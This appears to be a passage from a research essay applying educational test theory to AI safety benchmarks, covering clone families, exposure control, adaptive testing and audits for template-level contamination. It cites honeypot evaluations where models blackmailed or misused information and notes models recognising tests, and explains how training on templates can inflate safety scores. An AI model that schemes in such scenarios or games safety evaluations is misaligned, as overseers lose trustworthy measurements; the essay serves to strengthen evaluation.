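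Another case is university teaching, where lecturers often use software that gives each student the same problem with different numbers. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty in automatic item generation* found that the choice of numbers made no significant difference to difficulty in most of the problems studied. The exceptions came more often from features with fewer than ten possible values, because these sometimes changed the set-up of the problem. For example, replacing an upward force with a downward one can change what a student has to do. The cause was generally easy to see once the data had shown which problems varied in difficulty.

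Younger pupils are more sensitive to surface features. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, tested 612 picture-based mathematics items from 48 templates on 35,058 primary school pupils in Luxembourg. For each template, they held the mathematics constant in some items and changed only the illustrated setting, which experienced teachers and psychologists had chosen in the belief that it would not matter. It often did:

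| Grade | Number templates in which the setting changed difficulty | Geometry templates in which the setting changed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | half |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | between a half and a quarter |
| 5 | 2 of 8 | a quarter |

These counts show how often the setting made a statistically detectable difference, not how large the difference was. Still, the experts had clearly misjudged many of the features they classed as incidental. Items from some templates varied so much in difficulty that they barely formed a family. One grade 1 geometry template generated 48 items, and no combination of their known features could explain the differences in difficulty, so the researchers had to give each item its own difficulty.

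In eight number templates and eight geometry templates, the setting also affected pupils from immigrant families differently from other pupils. Language could not explain most of this, because the language pupils spoke at home had much less influence. Sonnleitner and colleagues reviewed the settings that had caused problems but found no common theme that would have let them predict the problems. So a feature can be an incidental for one group of people and a radical for another, just as it can for different models.

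The evidence from people therefore supports only the claim that carefully chosen templates for adults produce clones of similar difficulty. Extending this claim to language models is risky, because they can make errors after a change of wording that no adult would notice, as Llama-2 7B did with addition. Statistical checks can detect such effects. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) describes several ways to judge how interchangeable a template's items are, from rough measures to a formal test. When clones do differ, modeling the reasons helps. In simulations reported in *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023), including the effects of incidentals made ability estimates more accurate, especially when difficulty varied widely within families.

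### From an exam to a benchmark

A student taking the adaptive GRE test answered 28 questions, most or all of them from different families of clones. The effects of clones that were a little too easy or too hard largely cancelled out, and the scoring adjusted for differences in difficulty between families. A safety benchmark, by contrast, may give one model hundreds of clones from a handful of families, and its score is usually a plain failure rate that doesn't adjust for how likely each family is to make the model fail.

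Exam boards want a template to produce clones of equal difficulty, but very similar clones are less useful for estimating a general failure rate because the tenth adds little information to the first nine.

Suppose a benchmark has F families with m clones each, and the model answers each clone once. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Each result can then be written as a sum of three parts:

result = overall failure rate + family effect + remainder

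All clones in a family share the same family effect, which is positive if the model fails unusually often in that scenario. This effect has variance B, for "between families". The remainder differs from clone to clone and has variance W, for "within families". Even interchangeable clones have some within-family variance, because a model that blackmails in 40% of runs will do so on some clones and not on others.

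Averaging the m results from one family reduces the variance of the remainder to W/m. It does nothing to the family effect, which is in every one of those results. The average for one family therefore has variance B + W/m. The benchmark score is the average over F families, and if the families are independent of one another, its variance is

B/F + W/(Fm)

More clones shrink only the second term. More families shrink both.

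A single number, the within-family correlation, describes how alike the results from one family are:

ρ = B / (B + W)

At ρ = 0, knowing the family says nothing about the result. At ρ = 1, every clone of a family gives the same result. Putting ρ into the variance formula shows how many independent items would give equally precise results:

effective number of items = Fm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

However many clones a tester adds, this number can never exceed F/ρ.

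### Three families or sixty

Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs across all the situations the tester cares about. The total variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. With ρ = 0.3, B is 0.048 and W is 0.112.

A test with three families of 100 clones has a variance of 0.048/3 + 0.112/300, or about 0.0164. The standard error is the square root of this, about 13 percentage points. Three hundred independent items would have a standard error of 2.3 points. The effective number of items is 300/30.7, or about 10.

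If the tester spreads the same 300 items over 60 families of five, the variance falls to 0.048/60 + 0.112/300, or about 0.0012. The standard error is then about 3.4 points, and the test gives as much evidence as about 136 independent items.

| Families | Clones per family | Total items | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 14.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 12.8 | 10 |
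| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 7.2 | 31 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3.4 | 136 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.3 | 300 |

With three families, increasing the test from 30 items to 3,000 barely improves the estimate. The row with ten families resembles the propensity battery that Romero and colleagues generated with GPT-4o, which has about 300 items for each behavioural tendency, spread over ten contexts. If each context acts as a family and ρ is 0.3, those 300 items give about as much evidence as 31 independent items.

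The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At ρ = 0.05, three families of 100 would be worth about 50 independent items, and at ρ = 0.6 only about five. Real values could easily be as high as 0.3. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates were 0% on the original honeypots, 10% on the founder's records and 40% on the overruled experiment. Treating these as three families with 20 runs each gives a ρ of about 0.25. This estimate is rough because Lynch and colleagues had looked for scenarios that produced failures.

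(The correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 between GRE forms are a different quantity. They compare the difficulties of questions, each averaged over about 90 students, whereas ρ compares single results, which contain much more chance variation.)

### A perfect score on three families

The standard error can mislead when a test finds no failures. Suppose that the model from the example never fails in six out of every eleven families and fails in 44% of runs in the other five. Its overall failure rate is then 20% and ρ is 0.3, as before. If a tester picks three families at random, there is a 16% chance that the model is safe in all three, in which case the tester would see no failures in 300 runs.

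If those 300 runs had been independent, a clean result would have ruled out any failure rate above about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Three clean families rule out only a model that misbehaves in more than about 63% of the families in the domain, since at 63% there would still be a 5% chance of picking three safe ones. The small number of scenarios in the Haiku 4.5 suite was therefore a statistical weakness, separate from the model's awareness of being tested.

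The usual way to estimate the standard error fails here too. A tester would normally calculate each family's failure rate, then divide the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of F. This accounts for both terms of the formula without requiring ρ. But if all three rates are zero, the estimated standard error is also zero. Even when the rates differ, three are too few to show how much families vary. If family rates followed a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate.

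Running one prompt many times has the same limitation, but more severely. A hundred runs of Iris's item give a precise failure rate for that item, but they cannot separate the effect of the template from the effect of Iris's wording, which clones at least average out.

A comparison between two models is often more precise than either model's score. If both models tend to misbehave in the same scenarios, the family effects mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The formula still applies, but B is now the variance across families of the difference between the models. B can be small for two versions of the same model, but it would be large for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which responded so differently to a change of motive.

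### When the formula applies

These calculations assume that the families are a sample from a wider domain, such as every situation in which an assistant could gain by misusing information. A tester who cares only about the three scenarios in the test is not generalizing beyond them, so the between-family term drops out and the variance is W/(Fm). The standard error of the 300-item test then falls from 13 points to 1.9, though the 13-point figure still applies to conclusions about the model's general disposition. A developer checking whether a known fault has returned needs only the narrower result, so using hundreds of clones of one scenario makes sense in that case.

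In an intermediate case, where the domain contains only 12 scenarios and the test covers three of them, the between-family term shrinks by a quarter because that quarter of the domain is no longer uncertain.

Safety scenarios are rarely a random sample, because people write the ones that occur to them or keep the ones that made an earlier model misbehave. The formula accounts for random variation in which families are chosen but not for bias in the selection, and adding more families with the same bias will not remove that bias. Sixty templates by one author, all about an assistant that reads a company's email, may also be so similar that they behave more like one large family than 60 separate ones. The true standard error would then be well above 3.4 points.

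Training on the templates breaks the assumption completely, because the tested families are then no longer typical of the domain. The standard error on new clones may still be small, but it applies only to the families used in training.

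## Why must exposure limits cover templates as well as items?

Limiting how often each item appears does not protect a family of clones, because a test-taker can learn the template from any one clone. In the example below, each item appears in 5% of tests, but each family appears in more than 99%. Exam boards have mostly limited the use of individual items. They developed these limits for computerized adaptive tests, which tend to use a few items far more than the rest.

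### Why adaptive tests repeat themselves

An adaptive test begins with a guess at the test-taker's θ, usually the average for the population. The computer picks a question, scores the answer, updates its estimate of θ and picks the next question. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the test reaches a set length. Most adaptive tests pick the unused item with the most *Fisher information*, which measures how much the answer should narrow down θ. In the two-parameter model this is

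I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so the computer looks for items this person has an even chance of getting right. Because a is squared, an item with a discrimination of 2 can provide four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1.

This makes tests shorter. In simulations of a mathematics placement test, *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (Eggen, 2001) found that an adaptive test needed about 14 questions to place students as accurately as a 25-question paper test. But the rule also keeps picking the same highly discriminating questions, particularly at the start, when the computer has the same estimate of θ for everyone. In another of Eggen's simulations, 19 of the 680 questions in the bank each appeared in more than 40% of tests, while 454 never appeared, though about 100 of those were too hard for this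 test anyway. Picking questions at random spread their use evenly, but the test then needed about 34 questions instead of 28 and made the right decision for 91% of students instead of 95%.

If everyone gets the same few items, people can memorize and share them, as *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) points out. This happened to the GRE soon after it moved to computers. In 1994 the test-prep company Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take the test and remember what they could. Within a few weeks they had reconstructed 70% to 80% of its questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS suspended the computerized test for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also sued Kaplan, which agreed to pay $150,000 and stop memorizing questions, as Viadero (1998) reported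 in Education Week.

The president of ETS said in a deposition that a major concern was the high overlap between the tests that Kaplan's staff had taken, according to the advocacy group FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. Later, test-takers posted GRE questions on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. ETS looked at 40 countries and found a significant rise in scores only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, where it suspended the computerized test, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*.

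### Exposure rate and test overlap

An item's *exposure rate* is the share of test administrations in which it appears. *Test overlap* is the share of items that two test-takers have in common, averaged over all pairs of test-takers.

The two are closely related. If an item has an exposure rate of r, two people picked at random both get it with a probability of about r². Adding up r² for every item in the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by the length of the test gives the overlap. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, rearrange this as

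test overlap = r̄ + S²/r̄

where r̄ is the average exposure rate and S² is the variance of the exposure rates. With a fixed test length, r̄ is simply the length of the test divided by the size of the pool, however the computer picks the items. Only the variance depends on the selection method.

In one of their examples, each test has 20 questions from a pool of 360, so the average exposure rate, r̄, is 0.056. Picking questions at random gives almost no variance in exposure rates and an overlap of about 5.6%. Picking the most informative question each time gave a variance of 0.0138 in a simulation, which raises the overlap to 0.056 + 0.0138/0.056, or about 30%. Two people would then share about 6 of their 20 questions.

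### How exam boards limit exposure

The best-known control is a probability filter that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985. Suppose the computer would pick a certain item in 60% of tests and the exam board wants it in no more than 20%. The filter then lets the item through one time in three when the computer picks it. Otherwise the computer sets the item aside for that person and tries the next best one, which has its own probability of getting through. Turning away one item makes the computer pick others more often, so the exam board must find the right probabilities by simulating thousands of tests, adjusting the probabilities and simulating again. It must repeat this work when the pool changes.

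Chen and colleagues report simulations by Chang of a 30-question test, with a target of 10% for the Sympson-Hetter filter:

| Control | Highest exposure, 360 items | Test overlap, 360 items | Highest exposure, 720 items | Test overlap, 720 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | 100% | 34% |
| Some randomness in the first four picks | 72% | 36% | 64% | 34% |
| Sympson-Hetter filter | 14% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
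| Separate limits at each ability level | 10% | 9% | 10% | 6% |

Doubling the pool barely helped without a control, because the computer still tended to select the most informative items. The filter cut the overlap by more than two thirds, though some items exceeded the target. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) also found that the filter was the worst of three methods at keeping to a limit, although all three were practically equal in overlap and precision.

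The last row of the table matters because an item can be rare overall and still appear in most tests taken by people of one ability level. For this reason, *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends tracking the highest exposure within each ability band. The same could easily happen with AI models, since the leading ones are often close in ability and would tend to get the same items.

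Another approach is to stratify the pool by discrimination. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes this method, in which the computer uses items with low discrimination first and saves those with high discrimination for the end of the test. When an item's difficulty matches the person's θ exactly, a discrimination of 2 gives an information of 1.00 and a discrimination of 1 gives 0.25. When they are two units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 0.10, so the item with higher discrimination gives slightly less information. Early in a test the estimate of θ may well be that far off, so starting with low-discrimination items may lose little information.

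Still, a stratified test loses some information whenever the early estimate is good, and it needs items of suitable difficulty in every layer of the pool. It also sets no firm limit on any one item's exposure, which may be why several of the methods that Georgiadou and colleagues list combine stratification with a Sympson-Hetter filter.

Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, apply the limit before the test begins. Their method builds on the *shadow test*, a complete test that the computer assembles before each item. The shadow test is the most informative test, at the current estimate of θ, that includes every item the person has already answered and satisfies every content rule. The computer then gives the person the most informative unused item in it.

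To control exposure, the items each person is allowed to get are first chosen by lottery. An item's chance of being chosen goes down for the next person if it has appeared more often than the limit, and goes up if it has appeared less often. The exam board therefore doesn't need to run simulations in advance and can replace items at any time.

In a simulation with 753 LSAT questions and an exposure limit of 25%, 38 questions or reading passages exceeded the limit when there was no control, and their average exposure was 70%. With the lottery, none exceeded it by more than one percentage point, and the loss of precision was negligible. This result depended on the pool having enough good substitutes for the roughly 17 questions or passages that the lottery removed from each person's test.

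Exam boards can also rotate several pools, so that people who take the exam at different times or places get different questions. The main drawback is the number of items required. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, each item in one pool needs a clone in every other pool. Rotating such pools lowers the exposure of each item but does not change the exposure of each family.

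### Ten families of a hundred clones

Suppose a benchmark has ten families of 100 clones, and each test uses 50 of the 1,000 items, drawn at random. Each item has an exposure rate of 50/1,000, or 5%. The overlap is also 5%, well below the 15% that Chen and colleagues cite as a recommended maximum for college admissions tests.

For a test to miss a particular family, all 50 items must come from the other 900. The probability of this is

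(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (851/951)

which is about 0.0045. Each family therefore appears in about 99.5% of tests, usually with several clones, and about 96% of tests contain all ten families. Generating more clones makes the item figures look even better without changing this. With 1,000 clones in each family, an item's exposure rate falls to 0.5%, but each family still appears in more than 99% of tests.

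Sonnleitner and colleagues cite limited exposure of individual items as an advantage of templates. But the practice experiments suggest that this protects a test much better against memorized answers than against a learned method.

If each test uses f of the F families in a bank, the average family has an exposure rate of f/F, so limiting each family's exposure to 5% requires a bank with at least 20 times as many families as one test uses. Using fewer families in each test reduces the number the bank needs but makes the score less precise. The table shows this trade-off for a 50-item test, under the same assumptions as before (a 20% failure rate and a within-family correlation of 0.3).

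| Families in each test | Clones from each family | Standard error (points) | Families needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.4 | 200 |
| 25 | 2 | 6.4 | 500 |
| 50 | 1 | 5.7 | 1,000 |

Ten families per test looks like a reasonable compromise, but it still requires 200 different templates for one construct, whereas Haiku 4.5's honeypot suite had three.

### Limiting content as well as items

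Exam boards already limit the exposure of more than single items in one common case, when several questions share a reading passage. On the LSAT, for example, people who have seen a passage have an advantage on every question about it. Van der Linden and Veldkamp recommend limiting the exposure of the passage rather than of its questions. Each question can appear only with its passage, so this limit covers the questions too. A template could have the same kind of limit.

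*Content-exposure control* goes further and limits how often the same combination of radicals appears. In the figural matrices described earlier, if too many people have seen puzzles that combine the "addition" and "intersection" rules, the computer has to use a different combination. The replacement should be just as hard, or it will be less informative for the same person. The Graz review calls such items "psychometrically matched instances" and says that content-exposure control cannot work as intended without them. They are harder to produce than clones, because the test developer has to know how each radical affects difficulty.

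A simpler version is to label each item by its content and use the labels to find similar items after a leak. *Using Content Coding and Automatic Item Generation to Improve Test Security* (2022) describes a template that produces 528 questions about telling a cold from flu. Every detail, such as the type of cough or the temperature, has a code from a standard medical classification. If a question leaks, the exam board can search for others with the same codes and stop using them.

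How well this works depends on how much the exam board blocks. In the article's example, the board blocks only questions whose codes all match those of the leaked one. But in the printed samples, a temperature below 38°C always means a cold and a higher one always means flu. A student who noticed this in one or two leaked questions could answer many others that weren't blocked. Blocking every question from the template would solve the problem, and the article suggests writing a new template if much of the old one has leaked.

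The evidence for these methods is limited. The LSAT simulation shows that a computer can keep passages within a limit with little downside, but its simulated test-takers did not learn from earlier tests or share questions. The article on content codes is a demonstration with no test-takers. Neither shows how much a limit on families would reduce the advantage of people who have practised on clones.

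### Short safety tests

Researchers have begun to use adaptive tests for language models, mainly to save money. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used responses from more than 3,000 models to build adaptive versions of five ability benchmarks. The adaptive version of HellaSwag needed only about 41 of the benchmark's 5,600 items. To spread use across items, the computer picked each item at random from the five most informative.

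The overlap between models ranged from 11% to 24% on the five benchmarks. It was lowest on HellaSwag, but random selection there would have given less than 1%. In small pools, the method offered no protection at strict precision settings. For example, every model had to answer all 77 usable questions in the college chemistry part of MMLU. These figures count only items, so they would be the same even if all of a benchmark's items came from a handful of templates.

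*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shortened six safety benchmarks in two ways. An adaptive test picked the most informative items for each model. A fixed subset gave every model the same items, chosen because they had separated earlier models well. The paper then checked how closely the short tests reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models not used to choose the items. The table gives the rank correlations for both methods and for random items, where 1 means the same order.

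| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

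Six items were enough to rank models on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk. Random items did as well as carefully chosen ones on HarmBench and much better than them on SafetyBench, where they reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. Ranking models well does not mean that six items can estimate a model's failure rate. Spagliardi and colleagues also tested only single questions and requests, not agents in honeypots, and they caution that safety may not be a single trait.

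A short public subset is highly vulnerable to template-level contamination. Every model gets the same items, so each item has an exposure rate of 100%. If a developer trains a model on clones of six items out of 5,694, the model's score on the full benchmark should hardly change unless those families are very large, but the same training could determine its score on the six-item test. These items also best separate safe models from unsafe ones, so improving on them raises a model's rank the most. This is an inference, because Spagliardi and colleagues used existing models, whose developers could not have prepared for subsets not yet chosen.

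Adaptive selection helps less than it seems to. The adaptive test starts every model at θ = 0 and always picks the most informative item, so every model gets the same first item. The second item depends on whether the first answer was safe or unsafe, so there are two possible second items and at most four possible third items. Six steps can therefore use at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 items, and anyone with the published item statistics could work out which ones they are.

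On AIR-Bench, a random set of 38 items had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive test. A tester could therefore draw a new random set of 38 items for each round and give it to every model in that round. Each item would then have an exposure rate of 0.7%. If the 314 risk categories were families of equal size, each family would appear in about 11% of rounds. Random selection would limit family exposure far less on a benchmark with ten families, as the earlier example shows.

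### When one test is enough

Kaplan needed about 20 people and several weeks to reconstruct most of the GRE's questions from memory. A developer whose model runs on its own servers may keep an exact copy of every prompt that an outside tester sends. In the example with ten families, a single test would give the developer about five clones from each family. That is probably enough for a language model to infer the templates and write thousands of new clones, much as Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write scenarios that resembled their honeypots. One test can therefore expose a whole family, even if no two tests share an item.

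A developer might delete the prompts or agree not to train on them. If the developer has released the model's weights, the tester can also run the model on separate hardware, so the developer never receives the prompts. But when developers test their own models, as Anthropic did with its honeypots, they have the templates from the start, so no exposure limit can hide the templates from them.

The exposure rate is also a poor guide when one organisation takes the test many times. A student may sit an exam once or twice, but a developer may test dozens of versions of a model and keep all the prompts. Limiting how often each family is used slows the developer's collection of families but doesn't stop it. Suppose the tester has 200 families and draws ten at random for each test, giving each family an exposure rate of 5%. After 20 tests, the developer will have received prompts from about 64%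 of the families, and after 45 tests, about 90%.

Testing models is easier than testing students in one respect, because students post questions where strangers can find them, while a developer has little reason to share prompts with its competitors. A family that one developer has seen may still work for another developer's models, as long as nobody has published it. Testers would therefore do better to count each family's exposures separately for each developer. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest replacing exam questions once their total exposures reach a set level. If a developer keeps the prompts it receives and can train on them, testers can safely use a family with that developer only once.

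## Which comparisons show that a gain is confined to the templates?

A gain is confined to the templates if scores rise on new clones but not on items from new families that measure the same construct. To show this, an auditor has to test the model on both kinds of item before and after training and compare the changes in score. Education researchers have made similar comparisons since the early 1990s, because American state exams repeat the same types of question every year and teachers prepare pupils for them.

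### Five distances from training

A single held-out family shows only whether the gain reaches that family. A series of test sets, each less like the training data than the last, shows how far the gain extends. For the email template, the series might look like this:

| Test set | Example | Likeliest explanation if the gain reaches this set and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Trained items | Iris's item, exactly as in training | The model memorised the answers |
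| New clones | A fourth assistant, at a bank, learns of its manager's secret payments | The model learned the template |
| New families, same format | An assistant that handles email can delete its successor's files | The model behaves better in stories of this kind, or recognises them as tests |
| Same construct, another format | A model on a long coding task finds private messages belonging to the person reviewing its work | The disposition improved in tests, but perhaps not in real use |
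| Realistic use | Records of real work in which such an opportunity arose | The training changed the model's conduct |

Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, which distinguished the advice model from the models trained on lookalikes, belongs roughly in the fourth row. In practice, a gain will more often shrink from row to row than disappear at one row.

The absence of a gain on a test set is informative only if the test could have detected one. Misbehaviour that is already near zero can't fall much further, and a test may be too hard to show progress, as TrueDetective may have been for Olmo 3. The problem is especially severe in realistic use. If a model misuses information in one of every 10,000 real opportunities, an auditor who reads 1,000 records will probably find no misuse before or after training.

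To check whether the held-out families are sensitive enough to show an improvement, the auditor can train another copy of the model on material that teaches the construct directly, such as advice to users. If misbehaviour on those families falls for this copy but not for the copy trained on clones, the families can show an improvement and the clones failed to produce one. If neither copy improves, the auditor learns little.

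Sometimes the gains come in an unexpected order, such as a large gain in another format but none on new families in the original format. No simple account of learning predicts this, so the auditor should first suspect that the test sets differ in difficulty or are too small.

### A worked audit

Suppose a tester has 16 families about the misuse of information and picks eight at random. A developer trains a model on clones of those eight. The tester then runs 100 new clones of each of the 16 families on both the original model and the trained one. The figures are invented.

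| Families | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (new clones) | 24% | 4% | 20 points |
| Held out | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Difference | | | 16 points |

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences comparison. The 4-point fall occurred in families not used in training, so it is the best estimate of the general improvement. The remaining 16 of the 20 points are specific to the trained families. A developer who looked only at the clones would conclude that training removed five sixths of the misbehaviour, although it removed less than a fifth on the held-out families.

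The subtraction assumes that misbehaviour would have changed by the same amount in both groups of families if training on clones had taught the model nothing specific to their families. Choosing the families by lottery makes this a fair assumption on average. If the developer had chosen them, it might have trained on the ones that were easiest to fix.

The uncertainty has to come from the families, because each family is in effect one observation of how far the training reached. Suppose the falls in the eight trained families were 45, 3, 30, 8, 36, 6, 22 and 10 points. In the held-out families they were 21, −2, 12, −5, 13, −3, −8 and 4, where a minus sign means that misbehaviour rose. The standard deviations of these two lists are 15.6 and 10.3 points. Dividing each by the square root of 8 gives standard errors of 5.5 and 3.6 for the two averages, and the standard error of their difference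 is

√(5.5² + 3.6²) ≈ 6.6 points

With so few families, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors to either side, so the template-specific gain is 16 points, plus or minus 14. Treating all 3,200 runs as independent would have given a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of about 5 points either way.

From these figures, the tester can conclude that some of the gain is specific to the trained families, but can't estimate precisely how much. The general improvement is 4 points, give or take 9, so the training may or may not have helped elsewhere. Doubling the number of families would reduce the standard error from 6.6 to about 4.7, while using ten times as many clones would reduce it only to about 6.2, as the earlier variance formula implies.

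### Score inflation in state exams

The closest precedent comes from American schools, where rewards and sanctions for schools and teachers have increasingly depended on state test scores. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, distinguishes two ways preparation can inflate scores. Teachers may *reallocate* time towards topics the test emphasises and away from others, or *coach* pupils on incidental details of the questions.

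New York's exams made coaching easy. One seventh-grade standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Over four years the state set five questions on it, and four of them asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers with the same base. A teacher could tell pupils to choose the number with the biggest exponent and, if two tied, the one with the bigger number in front. Koretz points out that a pupil could follow this rule without knowing what an exponent is. The four questions were near-clones, and the rule would work just as well on another question like them.

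Researchers usually check for inflation by comparing gains on the state exam with those on an *audit test*, a test of similar material that nobody has much reason to prepare for. Most use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of pupils' attainment. Kentucky is a good case because its legislature had required the state exam to follow the NAEP's frameworks. Two years after the exam began, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state exam and not at all on the NAEP. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state exam as on the NAEP.

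These effects are much larger than those in most practice experiments, perhaps because schools had years to prepare. Studies of several states found that such gaps were common, but some states did not have them.

There is some dispute about the cause. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames lax test security, not high stakes, and argues that studies finding otherwise left out relevant variables. A gap between scores on two tests cannot settle this alone, because leaked questions would also produce a gap. But better security would not stop the exponent rule, because it works without leaked questions.

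Kentucky also shows that a high correlation between two tests doesn't rule out inflated scores. According to Koretz, the correlation between the state exam and the audit test stayed stable while scores on the state exam inflated severely. A correlation depends on how test-takers score relative to one another, so it need not change if nearly everyone's score rises. In the same way, a safety benchmark could still rank models correctly after every developer had trained on its templates, even though its failure rates had become far too low. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) also holds that evidence of validity from low-stakes testing is inadequate for a test used for accountability.

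### Audit items inside the exam

There is often no suitable separate audit test, and pupils may not try hard on one that has no consequences. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore proposed placing audit items inside the high-stakes exam itself. Some would cover relevant topics that the exam usually omits, and others would cover familiar topics in an unfamiliar style.

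For example, a test-preparation book in Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because exam questions on Pythagoras's theorem nearly always had whole-number answers. A suitable audit item would allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number, so pupils could solve it with the theorem but not with the memorised ratios alone. In the GRE experiment, the "matched" questions, which shared the mathematics of the originals but not their style, could have served as audit items.

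The main difficulty with audit items is when to introduce them. Items included from the exam's first year provide a baseline from before anyone has prepared, but the exam board does not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Items added in the third year can target those patterns, but it is then too late to measure a baseline, so if pupils do worse on the new items, the items may simply be harder.

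Exam boards normally put different years on one scale by repeating some questions, called linking items. Koretz and Béguin explain that this fails here because preparation makes the linking items easier too, and the board's calculations count the improvement as a real rise in ability. The inflation becomes part of the scale and also biases the estimated difficulty of the new audit items. The board can still check whether the gap between ordinary and audit items is larger for schools or pupils with more reason to prepare.

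*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of this method, all with New York's mathematics exams. The state was already known to have a problem with score inflation. Over the first three years of its eighth-grade exam, the average score had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a similar period. The researchers looked at pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, because schools gain most from getting these pupils over it.

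The method worked well in fourth grade, where the gap between ordinary and audit items was larger for these pupils, by a statistically significant margin, in all seven trials with usable data. In seventh grade, most of the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests that they were too similar to work as audits. One eighth-grade trial may instead have found nothing because the state had been trying to make its exams less predictable, which may have made the ordinary items almost as unfamiliar as the audit items.

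Many of the audit sections were also very short, with four items per pupil in one of the studies, so the gaps on many forms of the exam were too noisy to use. A clear gap in such a design is good evidence of inflation, but the lack of a gap is weak evidence that scores are sound. For language models, this means that held-out families that differ only slightly from the trained ones will tend to make training look more general than it was.

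A developer can keep a copy of a language model from before its safety training and run it on families written years later. An auditor can therefore wait to see which patterns the developer has trained on, write new families that avoid them, and still get a proper baseline. An exam board cannot do this, because it cannot return pupils to the state they were in before they prepared.

### Comparing a model with other models

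Outside auditors often have no access to the earlier version of the model. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead uses other models to estimate the score the model should have had.

The auditor needs a second test, the reference set, and scores on both tests from a range of other models. ConStat first finds where the suspect model's reference score would rank among those models. It then looks up the benchmark score at the same rank, which is the score to expect from an uncontaminated model of that level. A smooth curve fills in the values between the models. The estimated contamination is

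δ = S − H(R)

where S is the model's actual score on the benchmark, R is its score on the reference set, and H is the curve that converts one into the other. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference set. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. A simple comparison of 72% with 60% would have missed most of this, because the benchmark was much the harder of the two tests.

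ConStat detects different kinds of contamination depending on the reference set. With a reworded copy of the benchmark, it detects models that memorised the exact wording. With new items of the same kind, it detects models that memorised particular problems. With a different benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K, it detects gains that do not extend beyond the original benchmark.

A reference set made from the benchmark's own templates would miss a template-level gain completely. Take the model from the invented audit, which behaved well in 96% of new clones after training. If the benchmark and the reference set both consist of such clones, the model scores 96% on each. Other models also score about the same on both, so H(96) is 96, and

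δ = 96 − 96 = 0

Now let the reference set consist of the held-out families, where the model behaved well 82% of the time. Suppose that other models with 82% on those families usually score 80% on the benchmark. Then

δ = 96 − 80 = 16 points

This matches the result of the before-and-after audit, but only because the other models in the invented figures have the same gap between their scores on the two tests as this model had before training.

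To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated two small models in dozens of ways, by training them on half of a benchmark or on rewordings of that half. Using newly generated items as the reference set, ConStat detected 98% of the resulting models, while the best rival method detected 71%. But these models had trained on particular items, so new items of the same kind were enough to reveal the contamination. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well ConStat would detect training on templates.

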